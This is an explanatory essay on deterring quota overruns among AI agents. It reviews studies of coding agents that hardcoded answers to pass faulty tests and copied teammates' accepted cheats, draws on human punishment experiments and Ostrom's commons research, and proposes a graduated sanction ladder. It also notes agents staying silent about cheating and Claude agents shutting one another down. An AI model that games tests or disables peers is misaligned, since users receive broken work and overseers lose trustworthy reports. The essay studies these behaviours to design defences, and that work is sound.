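Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of members' code, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs left it out.

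Of the agents that saw even one accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record held no cheat, and 86% did once Vaid added a single accepted one. The same addition raised cheating by GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%, and by Luna from 44% to 96%.

Most agents still copied the cheating code when the record labelled it rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an accepted cheat was followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater.

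The habit could carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% against 32%.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. A cheat also provides working code for a test that honest code cannot pass, which would help explain why agents copied rejected cheats too. The second explanation hardly applies to the quota, since B needs no example to know how to make 40 calls. Copying might therefore be weaker there, though the service answers all of E's calls, and B could take that as acceptance.

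Ozer and colleagues found smaller effects overall. They put 1,260 agents running on seven models into teams with a scripted teammate. With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate was 66.2% when the teammate announced that it had cheated and that everyone did so, and 55.7% when it said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. The effect varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and two other models nearly always did, so a teammate could barely change their behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one.

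Some agents in this experiment treated a single teammate's cheat as a rule of the group. One noted that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although only the scripted cheater had told it so. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal practice after the cheater's message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. If nobody contradicts E, a newcomer to the search service could similarly conclude that the real quota is 40.

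Hearing that someone got away with a breach doesn't sway every model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental regulation that favoured suppliers that charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the assistant learned that another agent had escaped an audit, compliance fell clearly in only two models, by 41 and 28 percentage points. News that another company had been fined had a stronger effect, raising compliance.

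### What a warning changes

A warning is the easiest response that E and the others can see. Vaid tested warnings in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. The record didn't label any submission as accepted or rejected. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating was at 12% by that later round.

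The cheating spread mostly between neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But seeing only honest neighbours did not always help. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Without an explanation, a reader could learn only that the honest code had failed.

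In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 when one teammate did and 2 when two did. The first warning prevented 49 cases of cheating and the second prevented 10 more. Suppose B is deciding whether to copy E and overrun the quota, which would take about 8 more calls a minute from A. At the same rates, a first warning would save A about 5 of those calls a minute on average, and a second would save about 1. Nobody has tested whether these rates apply here, but a first warning could be well worth sending even when a second is not.

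Warnings worked less well once the record had labelled a cheat accepted. After that, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same warning followed an unlabelled cheat. When an honest agent left a note in the record, above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. The note may have failed because that record had labelled the cheat accepted, not because of where the note appeared.

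A warning must also arrive before the other agents decide what to do. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, 86% of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had written the wrong answer into their code before the scripted teammate posted anything, and none of them read its message. An honest example did not always reduce cheating. In a small additional test with teams of mixed models, 65% of agents cheated after the honest message, compared with 60% when the teammate was silent.

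Agents rarely speak up to the offender unprompted. Of the 420 agents in teams with the scripted cheater, 332 read its message, but agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything. Two Claude Opus agents answered the cheater directly and urged it to tell its user. The agents stayed silent partly because their instructions told them not to discuss their tasks with one another. The Claude models did mention the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports to their own users, while the other models did so in at most 20%. A designer who wants agents to warn their peers will probably have to give them explicit permission and a channel for it.

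The need for warnings also varies by model. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model tested was more likely to cheat after seeing one. These results don't establish a general ranking of developers, because *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 often copied a teammate's cheat and that GPT-5.5 almost never did.

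All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted, so the results don't show how often a first violation occurs in practice. The warning experiments in networks and small teams all used one model. Finally, a hidden faulty test hurts the user who receives the code, whereas E's overrun takes something from the agents that are deciding how to respond. Those agents might be quicker to object or to take more for themselves.

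The planted cheater in the networks kept cheating whatever anyone posted, so the warnings helped only through their effect on onlookers. That is a good reason for A to post its warning where B, C and D can read it, stating the agreed limit and what the log shows, and asking E to explain or stop. This may be enough if E didn't know about the quota. But if E is defecting deliberately, it would still gain 20 calls a minute by ignoring the warning.

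## Does costly punishment work among people?

E has read A's warning but still makes 40 calls a minute. The other four could give up some of their own resources to make the extra calls unprofitable. Economists have tested this response on people for decades, mostly in the public goods game. In some experiments punishment brought groups close to full cooperation, but in others it left them poorer than if nobody had been able to punish.

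### What it takes to cancel a free rider's gain

In the four-player game described earlier, a lone free rider earns 44 tokens instead of 32, and the three contributors earn 24 each. Now suppose that after each round the players see what everyone gave and can pay to reduce one another's income, and that each token spent takes three from the target. The free rider gained 12 by defecting, so four tokens are enough to cancel the gain:

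44 − 4 × 3 = 32

A fifth token would leave the free rider with 29, which is less than contributing would have earned.

The punishment makes everyone poorer in the round when it happens. The contributors spend 4 tokens to destroy 12 of the free rider's, so the group's total falls from 116 to 100. Any gain has to come in later rounds. If the free rider contributes fully from then on, the group earns 12 more each round and recovers the 16 lost tokens within two rounds. The contributors recover their 4 tokens in the next round, when each of them earns 8 more.

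That reasoning fails if the players never meet again. The punishers still pay, but the benefit goes to whoever is in the free rider's next group. Economists call punishment *altruistic* when the punisher cannot expect to gain from it. Players who cared only about their own earnings would never punish in this way, so free riders among them would face no punishment.

### What Fehr and Gächter found

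Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction on 112 students. Forty of them stayed in the same group of four throughout, while the other 72 joined a new, randomly drawn group every round. All of them played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it. Nobody learned who had punished them, and the computer shuffled the order of the players on the screen so that nobody could build a reputation.

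Unlike the penalty in the example above, each punishment point cut the target's income by 10%. Points became more expensive as a player gave more of them to one target. The first two cost a token each, but ten cost 30 tokens in total. Punishment was therefore cheap when several players shared it. If each of the three contributors gave one point to a lone free rider, they would spend 3 tokens in all and reduce the free rider's income from 44 to 30.8.

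| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens. In the last round without it, 53% of the same students contributed nothing.

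The students mostly punished those who gave less than the others, and punished them more the less they gave. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average. At that rate, a lone free rider's earnings would drop from 44 to about 14, which is far more than deterrence required. When students in fixed groups punished someone who had held tokens back, that person gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

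Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which no student met another twice. These students punished low contributors about as heavily as students in the other sessions had, and they kept doing so in the final round. They could not have been punishing to get better treatment later.

The researchers suspected that people punished out of anger, so they asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 tokens when the rest of the group had given 14 to 18. The median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who imagined being the free rider expected more anger from the others, with a median of 7. When the rest of the group had given only 3 to 7 tokens, both medians fell to 4. A questionnaire about imagined feelings can't prove that anger caused the punishment in the game, but anger would explain why people punish when they have nothing to gain, and why free riders expect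 to be punished.

Punishment was expensive. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. Fixed groups moved ahead in the fourth round and were about 20% ahead by the tenth, while reshuffled groups needed nine rounds to move ahead. Even in the tenth round, the fixed groups' higher contributions were worth about 9 tokens per person, but punishment reduced their lead to about 4.4 tokens.

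### Who does the punishing?

Second-order free riding is a problem here too. If three contributors share the four tokens in the first example, each pays 1⅓. A contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two saves that amount, and the temptation to do so grows with group size.

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy he called a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In the example, spending one token on this would be enough, since it takes 3 tokens from someone who saved only 1⅓ by not punishing. But each person would also rather leave that spending to others. A further norm could punish those who do, but it would need enforcing too, and so on without end. Boyd and Richerson's model avoids this regress by assuming that members punish at every level, an assumption that also allows the group to enforce useless norms.

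The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished without any metanorm, meaning a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. They couldn't have enforced one, because they never found out who had punished. Some people are apparently willing to punish even when others leave it to them, but this helps a group only if it has enough such people and they punish the right people.

In *third-party punishment*, someone whom the defection did not harm pays to punish it. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher argued in 2004 that such outsiders help to maintain social norms. An outsider has no loss to avenge and so may judge more fairly, but can have other motives. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) report nine experiments on third parties who can profit from punishing. They found that the profit motive undermines the cooperation that punishment is supposed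 to protect. If the search service gave C every call that C took away from E, C would have a reason to find violations, and E would have a reason to doubt C's accusations.

### Punishing those who cooperate

Players in these games can punish anyone, not only free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat, with 1,120 students. They adapted the design from Fehr and Gächter (2002). Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token a player spent on punishment took three tokens from the player punished.

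*Antisocial punishment*, which means punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, occurred in every city. There was very little in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but the students in Muscat and Athens punished generous players about as harshly as free riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
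|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Without punishment, students in Athens and Muscat contributed more than those in Melbourne, so the low figures on the right do not simply reflect selfish students. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment raised cooperation.

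Revenge explains part of antisocial punishment. In most cities, students who had been punished in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but they had good reason to suspect the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues suggest several other motives, including a wish to do better than others and resentment of people whose generosity makes everyone else look bad.

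The researchers also compared the results from each city with national survey data. Antisocial punishment was harsher where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These correlations across 16 groups of students don't establish causes, but they suggest that punishment among peers works best where people already agree on the norm and trust official institutions, and that it is a poor substitute for either.

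### When the punished player hits back

In most of these experiments, a punished player can't retaliate directly. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could punish back. Players retaliated for about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all.

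Nikiforakis (2004) reports a smaller first version of the experiment, with 84 participants, in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*. Players in fixed groups contributed 8.4 tokens on average when they could punish and retaliate, compared with 3.5 when they could do neither. When they could retaliate, though, contributions fell steadily, to an average of 2.7 in the last round. In a control session where players could punish but not retaliate, the average over all rounds was 14.8.

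Punishment also lost much of its effect on the people who received it. Only about 30% of them raised their contribution in the next round, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, perhaps partly because free riders saw how seldom anyone dared to punish them. One participant spent most of his money assigning 77 punishment points to the other three members, but they still did not cooperate, and by the end he was contributing less too.

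Only players who had been punished could act in the experiment's last stage, so nobody could enforce Axelrod's metanorm by punishing a cooperator who had failed to punish. Nikiforakis thought that allowing this might have increased cooperation.

Talking also seems to help. Andrighetto et al. ran a similar game in which players kept the same identifier throughout. When players could communicate, they contributed and earned more, whether or not they could counter-punish. The researchers also compared their results with earlier experiments and did not find that counter-punishment lowered cooperation. Perhaps retaliation does the most damage when players can't explain themselves, for example when the target of a silent penalty sees it as an attack.

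### Do groups that punish end up richer?

More cooperation does little for a group that spends all the gains on punishment. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so games lasted four rounds on average. Some participants could only cooperate or defect. Others had a third choice, paying 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

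The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of decisions in one version of the game, and from 43% to 60% in another where cooperation produced a larger benefit. It did not raise average earnings in either version. The players who punished most tended to earn least, and in the first version the top five earners never punished.

One of the games shows how this could happen. The first player cooperated, the second defected, and the first then punished four times in a row while the second kept defecting. The punisher finished with −10 and the defector with −9. More successful players responded to a defection by defecting themselves. They lost less that way, and it sometimes brought the other player back to cooperation.

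That advice is hard to apply to larger groups, where a player who stops cooperating also harms the other cooperators. The players in this experiment also gave up their chance to cooperate whenever they punished, whereas players in the public goods games could do both.

The games were also short. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, describes a study in which Simon Gächter and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had 207 people play a public goods game in fixed groups of three, for either ten rounds or fifty. Each token contributed gave every member half a token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

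In the ten-round games, players who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more than those who could not, but earned 4.7 tokens less per round. In the fifty-round games, they contributed 9.6 tokens more and came to earn about 3 tokens more per round. Since each extra token contributed earns the group half a token on balance, these figures imply how much the players lost through punishment:

10 rounds: 0.5 × 3.6 + 4.7 = 6.5 tokens per round
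50 rounds: 0.5 × 9.6 − 3 = 1.8 tokens per round

Players in the long games punished more lightly from the start, because they knew how long they would be together. Once everyone believed the threat of punishment, players rarely had to punish. But earnings collapsed in the fiftieth round, when some players took a last chance to free ride or punish without consequences.

These long games did not resolve the worry about retaliation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis, who ran a 30-round experiment with a wider range of punishments, cite evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when members can use it in so many ways. A group of agents may stay together for thousands of rounds, but E can probably retaliate in every one.

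In the largest test so far, punishment raised contributions in a public goods game, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on how the game was set up. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, sampling 360 combinations and collecting 147,618 decisions from 7,100 people.

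Most of the 14 features mattered in combination with others. For example, Alsobay and colleagues found that how much a longer game improved the results of punishment depended on whether the group could communicate. Gächter's result from fifty rounds therefore may not hold for a group that stays together but can't talk. A designer also can't assume that a punishment rule chosen from an experiment with one group size, one cost of punishing and one game length will work elsewhere.

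### Is it common outside the laboratory?

Fehr and Gächter describe how, during the American fuel shortage of 1979, drivers who pushed into petrol queues got into fistfights, and one of them was shot dead. They also mention the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas and expelled strike-breakers from football teams and choirs. These examples show that people punish defectors at some cost to themselves, but not that such punishment is what keeps queues and strikes going.

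The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks it remains unproven that costly punishment works among people. *Reciprocity, weak or strong?* (Guala, 2012) reviewed work by anthropologists and historians and found no evidence that small egalitarian societies enforce cooperation through costly punishment. Where people have solved cooperation problems in real life, they have typically used institutions that coordinate punishment, make it less burdensome and give members more reason to care about the future. The fisheries and pastures that Elinor Ostrom studied are well-known cases.

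Several critics took this as a denial that people have any urge to punish. In *Strong reciprocity is real* (2012), Guala replied that the experiments had shown that the urge exists, but not that it is effective in the field. This lack of evidence did not rule out costly punishment as a cause of human cooperation.

Rarity alone doesn't settle the question, because a threat that works leaves little punishment for an anthropologist to observe. The players in Gächter's long games also punished lightly. But if a norm depends on a threat, there should be some punishment when a newcomer or a cheat tests it, and Guala's objection is strong on this point. The miners don't really contradict it, because a whole community shared the work of shunning strike-breakers and already had a union to organise it. A miner acting alone would have carried a much heavier burden and had much less effect.

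### Punishing without anger, on someone else's budget

The arithmetic of deterrence applies to agents as well as people, provided that the agents have a comparable way to punish. E gains 20 calls a minute by overrunning its quota. If one call from another agent could remove three of E's, the other four could cancel the gain with 7 calls a minute between them, fewer than two each. If one call could remove only one of E's, they would need 20, or 5 each. They have already lost 5 each to E, so they would be left with 10 calls a minute each instead of 20.

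A real search service is unlikely to offer either option. The experiment sets the ratio of one to three, which gives the weakest player the same power as everyone else. A could refuse E a favour or flood the service with requests, but flooding would also harm B, C and D. Before asking whether an agent should punish, a designer would do well to check what the agent could do to the defector and what would be lost for each unit of harm.

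AI agents don't automatically share people's willingness to punish. An agent told to finish its owner's task with as few resources as possible resembles the selfish player of economic theory. It punishes only when it expects to gain, and it waits if B might punish instead. Among people, anger makes the threat of punishment believable even in the last round, when punishing no longer benefits the punisher. An owner can make an agent's threat believable by instructing it in advance to respond to every confirmed breach and telling the other owners about the instruction. This could be more reliable than anger, which depends on who is in the group. But E's owner has to believe that A's owner won't withdraw the instruction when following it becomes burdensome.

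The questionnaire suggests that anger also adjusts the response to the offence. Students were much less angry with a free rider when the rest of the group had given little too. An agent needs an explicit rule for this, or it may respond to 21 calls as it would to 40.

Agents can feud without anger. The three Claude agents that rewrote the same program shut one another down because each was trying to finish its task. Experiments on language models are needed to show how they punish in games of this kind, because it can't be predicted from the figures for students.

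E also may not learn from a penalty. People usually gave more after others punished them, perhaps because they felt ashamed as well as poorer. An agent with fixed instructions and no memory of the last session may carry on as before until its owner notices the work is running late and changes the instructions.

Nikiforakis also cites research by Carpenter showing that people punish less as the price of punishing rises. But A would be using its owner's calls, and unless its instructions tell it to conserve them, it could use up a day's quota punishing E over a principle its owner doesn't much care about. An owner who allows an agent to punish should therefore limit the resources it may use to do so to well below the loss that the punishment could prevent.

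The operator of the search service is in a much better position to punish E than any of the agents. It can lower E's quota to 10 with almost no effort, and two minutes at 10 calls cancel the gain from one minute at 40. E can't retaliate, because the operator has no quota to attack. The tokens that students took from free riders vanished, but the calls that E loses become available to the other four agents. A to D would therefore benefit a little from E's punishment, so the operator should check its own log before acting on their reports.

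## Why start with small sanctions?

The operator of the search service could cut E's quota by a few calls or block E for a week. Groups of people who share a resource have faced similar choices for centuries, and many of the groups that lasted began with something mild. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared mountain pastures, forests and irrigation canals whose users made and enforced their own rules, some for more than 500 years. The rules differed a great deal, but all the arrangements shared seven features, and only the larger systems had an eighth. Ostrom called these features design principles.

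| Design principle | What it would mean for the shared quota |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which agents may use the service and how much it can handle |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The quotas match the service's real capacity and what each owner pays |
| Collective choice | The owners can change the quota |
| Monitoring | Whoever checks the log is one of the owners or answers to them |
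| Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the breach was and on its circumstances |
| Conflict resolution | An owner can dispute a count quickly and cheaply |
| The right to organise | No outside authority overrules the owners' agreement |
| Nested organisation | Each owner's internal rules fit within the group's, and the group's within the operator's |

Ostrom found the fifth principle surprising because the first penalties were so low. Ostrom considered the list of principles still speculative and did not claim that a commons needs all of them. The cases were commons that had survived, so we cannot tell from them alone which features kept them going.

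### Pennies for stolen water

In the dry farmland around Valencia, Spain, farmers on each canal take turns drawing water, starting at the upstream end. Each takes as much as the crops need, so those further down never know exactly when their turn will come and are tempted to open a gate early. On Thursday mornings, the officials whom the farmers elect to run seven of the canals sit as a court outside the cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers, decide at once and set the fines.

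The fine books that Ostrom uses come from Castellón, which had a very similar system. Guards and farmers there brought 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 42% were for taking water out of turn or by some other illegal means, or roughly 200 a year. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 farmers each had 25 chances a year to steal water, which gives the recorded rate of theft:

200 / (1,000 × 25) = 0.8%

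Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, the rate would be only 3.2%. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again. The rules allowed high fines, yet farmers usually paid a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could afford.

The small fines should not get all the credit for this, because the next farmer in line usually stood nearby, watching the one whose turn it was, and guards patrolled the canals. Castellón is good evidence that low, flexible fines can go with high compliance. It is weaker evidence for raising fines with each offence, because Ostrom does not list earlier offences among the things that affected the size of the fine.

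Penalties did rise in three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. The villagers opened their common mountain land only on set dates, and most of the villages hired "detectives" to patrol it on horseback. A detective who caught an occasional offender settled the matter quietly by demanding cash and sake, which he kept. The offender also lost the harvest and had to pay the village to get back any tools and horses. The written codes set higher penalties for people with worse records, and fines ranged from very low to very high, depending on the offence and how readily the offender made amends. The most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment. Compliance was very high, though Ostrom gives no offence rates for these villages.

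The Swiss village of Törbel doesn't fit the principle well. A rule from 1517 lets citizens send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they can feed over the winter. The fines for exceeding the limit were substantial, and the official who collected them kept half. But herdsmen count the cows as soon as they arrive, because each family's share of the cheese depends on the number. Perhaps Törbel had less need for a small first sanction because an extra cow is hard to hide and hard to send by accident.

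Paying enforcers out of the fines looks risky, since Alam and Rai found that the chance to profit from punishing undermines cooperation. In Castellón, though, the fine was only a few pennies and the accuser got a third of it, which gave little reason to invent a theft. In the Japanese villages and on the Spanish canals, the users could also dismiss a guard who did the job badly.

### What a small fine can do

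Ostrom's explanation starts from quasi-voluntary compliance, a term from the political scientist Margaret Levi. People choose to follow a rule as long as most others do, but they know they can be forced to comply if caught breaking it. They resemble the conditional cooperators in the public goods experiments. A sanction can therefore help just by changing what people believe about one another.

Even a tiny fine gives people much the same information as a large one. The offender learns what the rule is and that somebody is checking. The offender also learns that others who try the same thing will probably be caught, so complying in future will not mean being exploited. Those who already comply learn the same when they hear about the fine. The person who caught the offender learns how common breaches are and why this one happened.

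A heavy fine does most harm when the offender had an excuse. A detective in the village of Hirano found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on a closed mountain. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the opening day too late. They paid their fine as a donation to the village school. If the village had banished them, it would have lost some of its most important members over what may have been the headman's mistake. Ostrom argues that even a large fine can make someone who normally complies resentful and less willing to comply in future.

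Hardship can justify letting a breach pass without even a small sanction. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village was taking wood illegally. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the problem to be temporary, and the thieves tried to take no more than they needed. The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, which draws on trials of farmers in the Spanish city of Mula, argues that allowing certain offences can raise social welfare.

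Such patience has limits. When a severe drought struck the village of Shiwa, a single broken dike could have done enormous damage, and even the guards were tempted. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

The main objection to small fines comes from the economics of crime. Following Gary Becker, economists have argued that harsh punishments lower offence rates, and breaking a rule seems worthwhile when the penalty is smaller than the gain. If E gained 20 calls and lost 5 each time it overran, it would benefit from overrunning every minute. As the Economic History Society explains, Ostrom answers that mild formal punishments can be enough when informal ones, such as shame and ostracism, accompany them. A farmer in Castellón paid a few pennies and also lost face in front of neighbours he would see for the rest of his life. E may have nothing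 comparable to lose, so the threat of a larger penalty later probably has to provide much of the deterrence that shame provides in a village.

### Fining strangers, and fining by agreement

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested in the laboratory whether people could protect a shared resource by talking, punishing one another, or both. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the design and gives results from this line of research.

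Eight players each received tokens in every round. They could invest them in a safe activity with a fixed return or in a common resource, where each extra token lowered the return on everyone's tokens. The group did best when it invested 36 tokens in the resource. If X is the group's total investment, its gain over the safe activity is proportional to:

X × (72 − X)

At 36 tokens this comes to 1,296. Suppose the other seven players invest 8 tokens each, or 56 in all. A player who invests x tokens then gains in proportion to x × (16 − x), which is highest when x is 8. If all eight players reason this way, they invest 64 tokens, and the group's gain falls to 64 × 8 = 512, about 39% of the best possible result.

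Players with 25 tokens each did even worse than that when they could neither talk nor punish. In some versions, they could pay a fee after each round to fine another player. The table shows how much of the best possible gain the groups obtained.

| What the players could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
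| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Punish only | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to allow punishment | 93% | 90% |

When players could not talk, punishment improved the use of the resource by 16 percentage points, but the fees and fines used up 28 points. Players mostly fined those who had taken a lot, but they also seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them. Groups that could talk before every round but had no way to enforce their agreements ended up better off than groups that talked once and then punished.

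Groups that voted for punishment lost only 3 points to fees and fines, and players in those groups broke 4% of their agreements, compared with 25% when players could talk only once and could not punish. Groups that can agree on a penalty may be more cooperative to begin with, which could explain part of this success.

Talking let players work out the best strategy, agree on what each would do, and criticise those who broke the agreement. When another researcher, Moir, told players only which joint strategy would earn the group most, they changed their behaviour for just one round. This suggests that a message to E should state the limit and ask E, or its owner, to commit to it.

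These experiments support starting with words and having the owners agree on the penalties in advance. They give less support to any particular scale of fines, because they did not compare rising penalties with fixed ones.

### Long-lived commons without a ladder

Historical records have since cast doubt on how common graduated sanctions were. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) note that works including reviews by Cox et al. and Baggio et al. credit such sanctions with making shared institutions more robust. De Moor and colleagues then examined the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, covering up to several centuries.

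| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of rule-making that involved sanctions | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Share with graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Share with sanctions that varied by circumstance or offender | 1% | 27% | 0% |

Where users had more say over their own rules, as in the Netherlands and Spain, more than half of the rules carried no penalty. De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who help write a rule understand the reasons for it and need less threat of punishment. In England, manorial courts made the rules, and by the end nearly all of them carried a penalty.

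When the Dutch did graduate their fines, the fines rose steeply. In 1806 the commoners of Raalterwoold set the fine for collecting manure at 2 gulden for the first offence, 6 for the second and 12 for each one after that. In Coevorden in 1617, an owner who put unbranded animals on the common paid 1 daalder, then another if he did not have them branded within eight days, and then lost the animals. Raalterwoold also had a version of Axelrod's metanorm, a 1704 rule that officials who failed to report certain offences owed four times the offender's fine.

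This is strong evidence against the idea that a commons needs rising fines to last. It is weaker evidence about what happened when someone broke a rule, because the archives don't record a neighbour's quiet word, and the fines in the written rules could differ from those people paid. Castellón's rules, for example, give the misleading impression when read alone that it punished water thieves severely.

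The two sides also define graduation differently. De Moor and colleagues count a sanction as graduated only if it rises with the number or severity of offences. Ostrom's principle also covers the context of the offence, so some of the Spanish penalties that varied by circumstance would satisfy it. In both accounts, commoners adjusted the penalty to the case, and a designer can do the same without assuming that only the number of past offences matters.

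### A ladder for the shared quota

Suppose the five owners agree on the following steps, with the operator counting overruns in any period of 20 minutes.

| Step | Trigger | What happens | Direct loss to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | First overrun | Another agent or the operator asks E and its owner for the reason | None |
| Warning | Second overrun | The operator states the limit, the evidence and the next step, where all the owners can see it | None |
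| Temporary limit | Third overrun | The operator caps E at 10 calls a minute for ten minutes | 100 calls |
| Suspension | Another overrun soon after the limit ends | The operator blocks E until its owner has dealt with the cause | All its calls |

E gains 60 extra calls from three overruns but then loses 100 to the limit, so it ends up worse off if it goes all the way to the third step. E would be removed for good only after all of these steps.

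A flat rule would instead impose the temporary limit at the first overrun. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, the 100 defectors overrun in half of all minutes, and the 900 compliant agents appear to overrun in 5% of them. If errors are independent, the two rules would produce the following results over 20 minutes.

| | Flat rule | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant agents that the operator limits | 64% | 7.5% |
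| The same, if errors occur in only 1% of minutes | 18% | 0.1% |
| Defectors that the operator limits | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Average wait before it limits a defector | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |

The ladder spares about 509 compliant agents a loss of 100 calls each, or 50,900 calls, but it allows each of the 100 defectors two more overruns, which take a total of 4,000 calls from the others. The flat rule would be better only if each extra overrun did more than about 250 calls' worth of damage, instead of 20. An agent that deletes shared files could easily do that much. The men of Shiwa did not wait for a second broken dike, and the operator should likewise be free to skip the early steps for a grave breach.

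E could also learn to overrun only twice in every 20 minutes, which would give it 120 extra calls an hour, a tenth of its quota, without ever reaching the third step. A separate daily count would make this visible. Over eight hours E would have 48 overruns, while a compliant agent would average 24 even at the higher error rate.

The ladder depends most on monitoring. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% protects compliant agents far more than adding another warning would. Monitoring need not take much extra work, though. On the Spanish canals, the farmer with the most to lose from a theft was already standing by the gate, and a log that all five owners can read would put A to D in a similar position.

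From the second step on, the operator also needs a memory of earlier breaches, and an error in that memory can move an innocent agent up the ladder. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe one working group of agents whose automatic memory file contained three false entries, which were plausible enough to survive until a later audit. They recommend storing the evidence with each shared record and marking a wrong entry as replaced, so that the correction stays visible. They studied a single system without a comparison group, but their advice suits a record of offences well.

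The record has to follow a *stable identity*. An owner can copy or rename an agent, so it is safer to attach the record to the owner's account, where all the owner's agents share one count.

An *appeal* has to be quick enough to matter. If an agent has lost half its quota for ten minutes, a hearing days later is useless. For a temporary limit like this, the operator could automatically compare the service's own count with the log behind the complaint. A suspension lasts longer and does more damage, so a person should hear the owner's side.

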